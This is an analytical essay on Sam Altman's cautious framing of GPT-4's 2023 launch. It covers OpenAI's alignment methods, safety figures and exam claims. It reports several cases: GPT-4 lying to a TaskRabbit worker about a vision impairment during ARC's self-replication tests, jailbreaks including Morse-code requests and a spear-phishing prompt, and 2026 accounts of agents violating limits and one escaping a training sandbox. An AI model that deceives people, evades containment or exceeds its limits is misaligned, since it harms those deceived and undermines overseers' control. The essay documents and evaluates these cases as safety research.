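# Sam Altman's "Still Flawed, Still Limited" Framing of the GPT-4 Launch, March 2023

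## The GPT-4 launch and what Altman said about it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-4 could also take images as input, though OpenAI did not release that feature to the public at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model in a Twitter thread. He called it the company's "most capable and aligned model yet" and, two sentences later, "still flawed, still limited". Fortune quoted part of the second phrase in a headline that afternoon, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023).

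### How OpenAI made the model, and some terms

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside the model. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this text came from public data, such as internet pages, and licensed data, and included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a wide range of ideologies. The resulting base model can do a lot, but it has only learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. OpenAI noted that the GPT-4 base model needed carefully designed prompts to answer questions at all.

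The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Later that month, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that in the simplest version, a person sees two outputs and says which is better, and that choice is fed back into the model. In practice, developers use many of these choices to build a predictor of what raters will like, then train the model to produce answers that the predictor scores highly. RLHF needs far less data than pretraining, and Altman said OpenAI understood its science less well.

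This second stage is most of what OpenAI meant by "aligned" in March 2023. OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that it used RLHF to bring the model into line with "the user's intent within guardrails", so an aligned model in this sense does what users want and stays within company policy. Researchers in the wider field usually set a harder standard, that a system reliably has the goals its makers want even when it is much more capable than they are. Altman distinguished between the two when Fridman asked him about it. He said that RLHF worked at the current scale, but that he did not think OpenAI had found "a way to align a super powerful system". "Most aligned model yet" therefore uses the narrower sense and compares GPT-4 with OpenAI's own earlier models.

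A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. OpenAI separates two kinds. When a model summarizes an article and adds things the article does not contain, that is a closed-domain hallucination. An open-domain hallucination is false information about the world that the model gives confidently, without a particular text to go by. OpenAI used the word "hallucination" but acknowledged in a footnote that it encourages people to think of the model as a person.

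In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find its faults before release. The system card takes its definition from earlier work, which describes red teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" carried out with an attacker's mindset. Among other things, red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break the rules it was trained to follow.

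The system card sets out GPT-4's risks and the measures OpenAI had taken against them. OpenAI issued it with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes what the model could do. The card also covers arrangements around the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It compares GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the sample outputs to illustrate particular dangers, so they don't show how often the model went wrong.

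### From August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. Neither fact was public when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the huge number of people who first tried it were using a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

ChatGPT's success turned an existing rumour about GPT-4 into a frenzy. *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that people who followed the field had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on something of that name. Altman felt he had to lower expectations, and he did so in January 2023 in an on-stage interview in San Francisco with the journalist Connie Loizos for her publication StrictlyVC.

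Loizos asked about a graphic then circulating on Twitter that compared GPT-4 with its predecessor. The Hindu reported that the graphic made the older model's training data look like a speck beside the new one's, and that Altman called it completely false. According to the lightly edited *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he then said that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". He was referring to their expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at every kind of task. He said that OpenAI did not have AGI and that "we're going to disappoint those people".

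In January 2023, Altman was asked whether GPT-4 would come out in the first half of the year. He gave no date, saying it would come out "when we are confident that we can do it safely and responsibly". He added that in general OpenAI would release technology more slowly than people wanted and "sit on it for much longer". Going by the system card, GPT-4 had finished training about five months earlier. Altman was lowering expectations of a model his company could already use, so his remarks are better evidence of what he thought of it than a guess about a future product would be. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after he made them.

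In March, Altman returned to two other points he had made that evening. He had described ChatGPT as "a very weak and imperfect system" that OpenAI would improve a little at a time, and had argued that this was better than presenting society with a powerful system all at once. Later in the StrictlyVC conversation, according to a summary of the video, he said he had expected about a tenth of the excitement over ChatGPT. He thought the technology gave people a false idea of how good it was because it was impressive without being robust, which is very nearly the caveat he would attach to GPT-4.

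### The thread of 14 March

The opening post, which OnMSFT's *OpenAI head Sam Altman announces ChatGPT-4* (2023) reproduced that day, included the praise, the caveat and the terms of access. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version of the chatbot, could use GPT-4 at once. Developers could join a waitlist for the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. OpenAI also capped subscribers' use. It attributed both limits on the text version to computing capacity rather than safety, saying it expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

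After calling GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited," Altman added that it seemed "more impressive on first use" than it did after a person had spent more time with it. This is compatible with OpenAI's launch announcement, which said that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was subtle in casual conversation and appeared only when a task was complex enough. OpenAI was comparing two models, while Altman was comparing a user's first impression of one model with the same user's later opinion. A person could find GPT-4 clearly better than GPT-3.5 on hard problems and still trust it less after a month than on the first day.

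It is less clear what standard Altman had in mind when he called the model flawed. He may have meant that it had faults that mattered to people using it at launch, or he may have been making the weaker claim that it would look poor beside whatever came next, which is true of most technology. He used both standards. Shortly after the launch, he described GPT-4 to Fridman as a very early AI, slow and buggy, and compared it to the first computers, which also did few things well but still pointed towards something important. A year later he told Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks", which Morris (2024) called surprising in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*. The remark is milder in the longer quotation in Quartz, where he explained that he thought it was OpenAI's job to live a few years in the future and remember how today's tools would look from there. The documents OpenAI published with the model cover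 the first kind of flaw, and his words are best checked against them.

In his next post, Altman wrote that GPT-4 was more creative than OpenAI's previous models, hallucinated "significantly less" and was "less biased". He gave no figures for these three claims. He also wrote that it could pass a bar exam, the US test for admission to legal practice, and score 5, the top mark, on several Advanced Placement exams for American high school students. (OpenAI had run these exams as simulations, using published or purchased papers.) He mentioned a version that could handle about 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at once. OpenAI said this was some 50 pages of text. Altman was franker about bias with Fridman, telling him that he had not been proud of how ChatGPT behaved when it first came out on GPT-3.5, and that GPT-4 was much better.

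Altman devoted one post in the thread to image input. He wrote that OpenAI was previewing the feature and needed time "to mitigate the safety challenges". Meanwhile, it was available through one partner, Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision. The launch announcement mentions the single partner and the aim of wider availability but does not attribute the delay to safety. The system card does not cover image capabilities, so it does not explain what the safety challenges were.

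Altman then told developers that they could now write a "system" message, an instruction that sets the model's manner for a whole conversation. His examples were an AI that always answers in the style of Shakespeare and one that always answers in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. He did not mention in the thread that system messages were also the easiest way to jailbreak the model, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. OpenAI was also publishing the code of Evals, its software for testing models, so that outsiders could report weaknesses. The code came with a sample set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong.

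In his last post, Altman wrote that the initial training had been finished for quite a while, and that it had taken "a long time and a lot of work to feel ready to release it". He also asked for feedback on the model's shortcomings. About seven months passed between August and mid-March, and OpenAI (2023), on its product page for GPT-4, said it spent six of them making the model "safer and more aligned". Guzman took the request for feedback, along with the January remarks, as a sign that Altman had "set the bar low". That may well be right about his tactics, but the low expectations he set could also have been accurate.

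### The ABC News and Fridman interviews

Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News interviewed Altman on 15 March, the day after the launch, and the network published the interview on 16 March. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) reported that he again called GPT-4 "not perfect". He most tried to warn people about the "hallucinations problem". He advised them to think of the model as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database", check what it told them, and not use it as a main source of accurate information.

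He spent more of that interview on misuse than on error. He worried about large-scale disinformation and, now that the models were getting better at writing code, about cyberattacks. He also expected other developers to build similar systems without OpenAI's safety limits. He told Jarvis that people should be glad OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of the technology. In the thread, he mentioned none of this, and "flawed" and "limited" sound like complaints about a product. Some of the danger he described to Jarvis comes from GPT-4 working well, so a model that wrote flawless code would worry him more about misuse.

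The conversation with Fridman was longer and more technical. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023) came out on 25 March and was recorded within days of the launch, since Altman refers in it to reactions "this week". He repeated that GPT-4 was the most capable and most aligned model OpenAI had released. But he now applied the caveat to the safety work, which he had not done in the thread, saying that after months of testing and new alignment methods, "we didn't get it perfect, by far". His own standard was that alignment should increase faster than capability, and he thought OpenAI had made reasonable progress on that.

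### Three claims to test

The launch statements contain three claims, and evidence for one does not settle the others. For example, GPT-4 could be better aligned than any earlier OpenAI model and still be too unreliable for some of the things people would use it for.

1. GPT-4 was flawed and limited. Altman said so in the thread and in both interviews, and hardly anyone disputed it. What his wording leaves out is which flaws, how often they occurred and how much they mattered, and why a company that knew about them thought the model fit to sell.
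2. About six months of work after training had made it better aligned. This is a claim about change, so it depends on the starting point. OpenAI's documents use two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-early, and a large improvement over a version with few safety measures may be a modest one over the product already on the market.
3. The details of how OpenAI built GPT-4 were too sensitive to publish. Altman did not raise this in the thread. It comes from the technical report, where OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware or the makeup of its training data, and cited both competition and safety as reasons.

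## What was flawed and limited, and why OpenAI released it anyway

Altman used "flawed" and "limited" together, but a flaw is an error in something the model should be able to do, such as answering a factual question, while a limit is something it cannot do at all. OpenAI described both kinds of problem in the technical report and wrote that earlier GPT models had similar ones.

### Flaws and limits

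OpenAI treated hallucination as the most important flaw. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis, the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models can tell true statements from false ones that sound right. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's accuracy on the test was around 60% after its work on hallucinations. The test's makers chose questions that models were likely to get wrong, so GPT-4 probably made fewer errors in ordinary use, but OpenAI gave no error rate for that, only comparisons with its older models.

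GPT-4 also made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its ability in so many subjects. It could accept obviously false statements from users and introduce security holes into code. It failed to double-check its work when it was likely to make a mistake.

Another flaw was poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence did not match its accuracy well. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It grouped the answer options A to D by the probability the model gave each one, then checked what share of each group was correct. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, made calibration significantly worse.

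OpenAI did not explain why. One plausible reason is that the raters in RLHF preferred answers that sounded more certain than was justified. ChatGPT users never saw these probabilities and could judge the model's confidence only by its wording, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 did not always admit its limitations accurately.

GPT-4 was also limited. It knew little about events after September 2021, when most of its training data ended. It could take only a certain amount of text into account at once, called its context window. It also did not learn from experience, so a correction in one conversation did not carry over to the next. These limits could lead to flaws. If someone asked about an election in 2022, GPT-4 might make up a winner instead of saying that its knowledge stopped earlier.

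OpenAI had eased some of the limits within a year. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Fridman describes the context window growing from 8,000 tokens in GPT-4 to 128,000 in the later GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had also started to give ChatGPT a memory of past conversations. Altman was less hopeful about hallucination, saying "we're not going to have it all solved this year", though he expected upcoming versions to be a lot better.

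### What the exam results covered

OpenAI's exam results are the best-known evidence of what GPT-4 could do, and they also show how uneven it was. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which OpenAI placed around the 90th percentile, compared with around the 10th for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got a 5 in nine of fifteen Advanced Placement subjects, or seven without image input, which the public did not yet have.

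GPT-4 got a 2 on both AP English exams, the same as GPT-3.5. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site Leetcode but only 3 of 45 hard ones, and its rating on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, was below the 5th percentile. It scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the US test for graduate school, yet a person with that score would not normally get a 2 in AP English Literature. High marks in one subject were therefore a poor guide to its performance in another, even a closely related one.

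The 90th percentile is also doubtful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, noted that the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and that OpenAI cited no source for its figure. He found a similar figure in charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez kept OpenAI's score of 298 and compared it with other groups:

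| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last row compares GPT-4 with people who qualify as lawyers. OpenAI's claim was about test takers, so the fairer figures are the 68th and 62nd percentiles. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays, which make up half the total score. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, those researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile.

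Altman had claimed less than OpenAI did. He wrote in his thread that GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but gave no percentile, and Martínez's figures don't contradict him. Passing the exam did not make GPT-4 fit to practise law, and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from using its models to offer legal advice.

### The argument for release

Altman gave his reasons for releasing an imperfect model in an ABC News interview that Good Morning America reported. He argued that wide use reveals faults a laboratory would miss, and that society needs time to get used to the technology. He also said OpenAI would not get it perfect the first time, but that it was important to learn "while the stakes are relatively low" and mistakes were still tolerable.

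GPT-4's training is good evidence that wide use reveals faults. To reduce hallucinations, OpenAI trained the model partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. Most of the prompts it used to teach the model what to refuse also came from real use. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within a few months of its release, and no group of testers could think of everything so many people would ask.

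But users can only report the mistakes they notice. OpenAI warned in the system card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful. A user checks it on a familiar subject, finds it right, and then trusts it on an unfamiliar one. To take invented numbers, if a model is wrong 20% of the time and users catch four-fifths of its errors, they miss errors in 4% of answers. If a better model is wrong only 10% of the time, but users have relaxed and catch two-fifths of its errors, they miss errors in 6%. OpenAI's early studies also suggested that cautious wording could make people trust the model more. In 2024, Fridman raised a similar worry with Altman, who was "of two minds" about it. Altman thought people knew that models hallucinate and would check anything critical.

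Most of what OpenAI knew in March 2023 suggested that the stakes were low. Outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building exploits for them. When red teamers asked about weapons, its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong. GPT-4 was safe partly because it was flawed, so fixing its flaws would raise the stakes.

OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this system, given a little money and a cloud server, could earn more money, set up copies and make itself harder to shut down. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved,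 and falsely told the worker that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves.

ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for these tasks, and it did not have the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at solving problems and had a longer context window, both relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. It also wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge the risk reliably. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without that testing. Altman was probably right that GPT-4 was not dangerous in this way, but he had only preliminary evidence.

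The argument about time to adapt is harder to assess. Altman asked ABC's viewers to imagine OpenAI building GPT-7 in secret and then dropping it "on the world all at once". Releasing GPT-4 first gave people more warning. However, a release also encourages competitors to move faster, which leaves less time to prepare for later models. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good competition records to study this risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

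OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay. It said that concern about racing was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work, and that its forecasting methods were experimental. It did not say how large an effect the forecasters expected, so outsiders could not weigh the benefit of early exposure against the harm of a faster race. By 2024 Altman was unsure about the pace of releases. He told Fridman that OpenAI did not want to give the world "shock updates", but that people still experienced its releases as leaps, so "we're somehow missing the mark".

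On 22 March 2023, eight days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. Altman replied at an MIT event in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

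That May, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, made a broader case against stopping. It argued that halting the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because costs were falling, more organisations were joining in, and enforcement would take "something like a global surveillance regime". This is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban, but a much weaker one to a six-month pause among the few companies that could then train a model beyond GPT-4.

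### Candour or expectation management

Altman's caveat can be read as candid because it was true and he kept giving it when he had no need to. OpenAI's documents support the caveat in detail. In launch week, he also advised ABC's audience not to rely on GPT-4 for facts, which was unusual for a chief executive. He still held this view in 2024, when he told Fridman that GPT-4 showed "a glimmer of something amazing" as a brainstorming partner but did not often succeed at tasks with many steps.

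There is also evidence that Altman was managing expectations. He had been trying to lower them since January 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that he did so again two years later, telling fans on X to cut their expectations by "100x" amid rumours that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Calling a product "still flawed" also carries little risk for a company when it doesn't say where the flaws are. In the same ABC interview, Altman looked forward to "medical advice for everybody" that would be better than what people could get today, although OpenAI's policies barred the use of its models for health advice.

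Altman's warning was probably both true and useful to OpenAI. According to the forecasters, there was also a safety reason to keep the launch quiet.

OpenAI presented its later models more confidently. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Altman compared it to a PhD-level expert in any subject, though he also told reporters that it could not keep learning after release, a limit OpenAI had also listed for GPT-4. In 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence", according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. GPT-6 Astra followed that September, and Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* describes OpenAI's claims about its capabilities and alignment as confident.

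Better models deserve fewer caveats, so the change of tone is not in itself evidence that OpenAI had become less honest. Astra fits this explanation less well. Within days of its launch, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI companies could not go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", because too much about aligning and monitoring their models was still unsolved.

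### The low-stakes premise in 2026

In March 2023, Altman told ABC that a model like GPT-4 "waits for someone to give it an input" and was "very much in human control". By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It also cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that OpenAI's agents had declined to manipulate people during that breach but had violated other limits. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to contain it.

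Those stakes do not seem low. Yet earlier in 2026, Altman had described OpenAI's decision to hold back its much weaker 2019 model, GPT-2, as a "misplaced worry", and had again argued for deploying systems and learning from the results.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 partly to find out what safeguards it needed, whereas the proposal would require safeguards before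 the next increase in capability. Altman and Brockman still think it imperative to build smarter AI.

They gave no number for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Good faith is also in question. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

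They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the average negative log of the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 from GPT-6 onwards. 苏 also warns that scores are hard to compare when the companies use different data, and that perplexity does not directly measure task performance.

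OpenAI ran into the second problem with GPT-4. Shortly after training began, the company accurately predicted the model's final score on this kind of measure, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But it still found some abilities hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. A company could therefore predict when a model would cross a perplexity limit, but not everything that model would be able to do.

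## The claim of better alignment after six months of safety work

When Altman called GPT-4 OpenAI's most aligned model, he meant alignment in the narrower sense of following users' wishes and company policy. He told Fridman that RLHF, the main method behind the claim, was maybe "not even mostly an alignment capability", because much of what it did was make the model more usable. He thought people outside the field did not realise how close alignment and capability were, and that the work of making GPT-4 safer looked very similar to OpenAI's other research and engineering.

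In this narrow sense, the claim is fairly easy to test. OpenAI asked people which answers they preferred and counted how often the model produced something it shouldn't, and GPT-4 did much better on both measures. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the six months of safety work, and whether OpenAI and Microsoft followed their own procedures during that time.

### How OpenAI trained the model to refuse

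OpenAI began the work by engaging more than 50 outside experts to red-team the model, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, and turned some of their findings into training data. One expert got an early version to write steps for making a dangerous chemical at home, so OpenAI collected more examples to teach the model to refuse such requests.

RLHF came next. Contractors wrote good answers for GPT-4 to imitate and ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict what raters would like.

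OpenAI's instructions to the raters had not covered every case, so the model still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and it also refused harmless requests. An early version would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. Altman told Fridman that he disliked "the feeling of being scolded by a computer".

To correct both faults, OpenAI added rule-based reward models. Each of these is GPT-4 itself, given a written rubric and asked to grade an answer. The rubric is laid out like a multiple-choice question. A simple one has four options:

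- a refusal in the style OpenAI wants
- a refusal in the wrong style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with forbidden content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The actual rubrics were more detailed. One that OpenAI published in the system card has eighteen options and distinguishes a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons.

OpenAI then uses the grade in training. The model gets a reward for refusing prompts that ask for something forbidden and for answering prompts that OpenAI knows are safe, so it cannot score well by refusing everything.

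Roughly, the model learns to maximise R = h + w·g, where h is the predicted human preference, g is the grade from the rubric and w is a weight. The weight matters because h and g can conflict. Suppose the reward model scores a fluent but harmful answer at 0.8 and a curt refusal at 0.3, while the rubric grades them 0 and 1. The harmful answer gets the higher total when w is 0.2 (0.8 against 0.5), but the refusal does when w is 1 (1.3 against 0.8). OpenAI wrote that it computed weights to overcome such unwanted preferences and rewrote some of the conflicting training data.

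OpenAI also needed prompts close to the line between allowed and forbidden. It had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but allowed ones, then used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. Raters also tried to get around the rules, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. It said this made the model more robust but did not solve jailbreaks.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 to help correct the model's own closed-domain hallucinations. OpenAI had it answer a prompt, list the hallucinations in its answer and rewrite the answer without them. If GPT-4 then found no hallucinations in the new version, the two answers became a training pair, one worse and one better. Otherwise the process could repeat up to five times. This takes little human effort, but a false statement that GPT-4 fails to detect can end up in the "better" answer.

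### What the safety figures measure

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on several measures:

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Requests for disallowed content | 82% less likely to respond |
| Sensitive requests, such as medical advice | followed policy 29% more often |
| Toxic output on a public set of prompts | 0.73%, down from 6.48% |
| Answers that human raters preferred | 70.2% of prompts; 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
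| Avoiding open-domain hallucinations | 19 percentage points higher |
| Avoiding closed-domain hallucinations | 29 percentage points higher |

The preference result is the most direct measure of whether the model did what users wanted. Raters compared answers to 5,214 real prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. A score of 50% would mean no difference, so 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo is a clear but moderate lead. OpenAI had removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so the result measures GPT-4's helpfulness on ordinary requests and is only weak evidence about its safety.

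The 82% figure is relative, so for every 100 forbidden requests that GPT-3.5 answered, GPT-4 would still answer 18. OpenAI used deliberately challenging prompts, so both models would fail less often in normal use. The toxicity result is easier to interpret because OpenAI reported both models' rates and used a public test that others could try to repeat. The test, RealToxicityPrompts, is a collection of 100,000 sentence snippets from the web.

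Outsiders could not do the same with most of the rest. OpenAI wrote the disallowed-content tests itself and used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers to judge the answers. It built these tests partly to compare versions of the model during training, and aimed them at the same kinds of content it was training GPT-4 to avoid. This is a sensible way to track progress, but the figures describe the areas where OpenAI had tried hardest, and a problem nobody there had thought of would not appear in them.

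In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal adversarial factuality tests. In the technical report, OpenAI reported a gain of 19 percentage points on tests it described the same way. If the tests are the same, the 40% is a relative increase, from about 48% for GPT-3.5 to about 67% for GPT-4.

About 33% of GPT-4's answers still failed, down from about 52%, a relative drop of a little over a third. OpenAI had chosen the questions to be hard, but on its product page it called GPT-4 "40% more likely to produce factual responses" on internal evaluations, without the word "adversarial". A customer could easily have taken that as a figure for everyday questions.

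### How much the six months contributed

Almost all of these figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was the more capable model even before any safety work began, so the differences reflect both its capability and the safety work. OpenAI would have had to publish the same figures for GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch to isolate the effect of the safety work. It wrote that the launch version was "significantly safer" and illustrated this with pairs of answers, but it had picked those examples by hand.

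TruthfulQA offers the best evidence on this point. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. OpenAI reported that accuracy had roughly doubled from 30% in an earlier version. This strongly supports the idea that work after pretraining made GPT-4 more truthful, even though it also made the model's confidence less accurate.

OpenAI noted that it had not checked the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. It also described the RLHF behind the gain on TruthfulQA as the same process it had used for GPT-3.5. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had built "a whole bunch of new ways to align the model", which may well include the rule-based reward models, but the TruthfulQA result is not evidence that the new methods worked.

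Altman's claim in the thread that GPT-4 was "less biased" has weaker support. He told Fridman that many critics of GPT-3.5 agreed with him. But OpenAI wrote that both GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch continued to reinforce social biases. It also wrote that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop it from stereotyping people in answers to harmless ones.

OpenAI had also designed and tested most of its safety measures in English, from an American point of view. In a later revision of the system card, the company acknowledged that GPT-4 would sometimes accept a request in Morse code that it refused in plain English. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise the familiar forms of forbidden requests better than what made them forbidden.

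### A red teamer's account

Nathan Labenz, who ran the company Waymark, got access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022 and then joined the red team. He published his account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in November 2023, during the few days when Altman was out as CEO. He wrote that the project "wasn't up to par". Only half of the roughly 30 participants were engaged, most had little skill at writing prompts, and OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. Labenz worked on it 80 hours a week for two months, mostly alone.

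The version he tested would help with almost anything, however harmful. Late in the project OpenAI supplied another version, which it expected to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories, but it failed to refuse one of the most obvious ones he could think of. He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 anyway, because the good would greatly outweigh the bad. But he also said that the company did not have the model under control, and that without better safety methods the next generation might be too dangerous to release. When he asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release, OpenAI would not tell him.

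Labenz then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company. This account is his own, but as a tester he was in a position to judge his main complaint, that OpenAI would not discuss its safety plans with its testers.

Labenz's count of 30 people and OpenAI's "over 50" can both be right, because OpenAI ran several rounds of testing and he left before ChatGPT came out, with more than three months of work on GPT-4 still to go. He could not see that later work, but he found ChatGPT's controls far more effective than those he had tested. He called it "a major positive update" that OpenAI had tried those controls on a weaker model first, and by November 2023 he thought the company had struck an impressive balance between adoption and safety.

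One of Labenz's tests supports the criticism better than his general impressions do. He had found a prompt that made the model carry out spear-phishing, or tricking a particular person into giving away information. He wrote that it worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused the original prompt but still complied with a subtler one. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost.

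The timing of OpenAI's tests is another reason to doubt the claim. The outside experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and with precursors of the launch version. OpenAI dated its internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch to 10 March, four days before the release. It had tested similar versions earlier, but four days left little time to fix any serious problems that turned up.

### Bing, India and the board

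In February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing that ran on a version of the model. Microsoft confirmed this on launch day. Some of the public was therefore using GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished preparing its own version. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review models before they went into use.

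Microsoft had already bypassed the Deployment Safety Board in India, according to testimony reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

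Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had reported the same episode in The New Yorker that April. In the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took board member Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said "it just was kind of completely ignored".

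The accounts differ on what Microsoft did. Farrow and Marantz write that it released an early version of ChatGPT. Campbell called the product GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also calls it GPT-4 but describes a test rather than a release. The name probably doesn't matter much, since people often used "ChatGPT" loosely. Whether it was a test or a release matters more, because a small trial would have exposed far fewer people to a model that nobody had reviewed. The accounts agree that Microsoft went ahead without the required approval.

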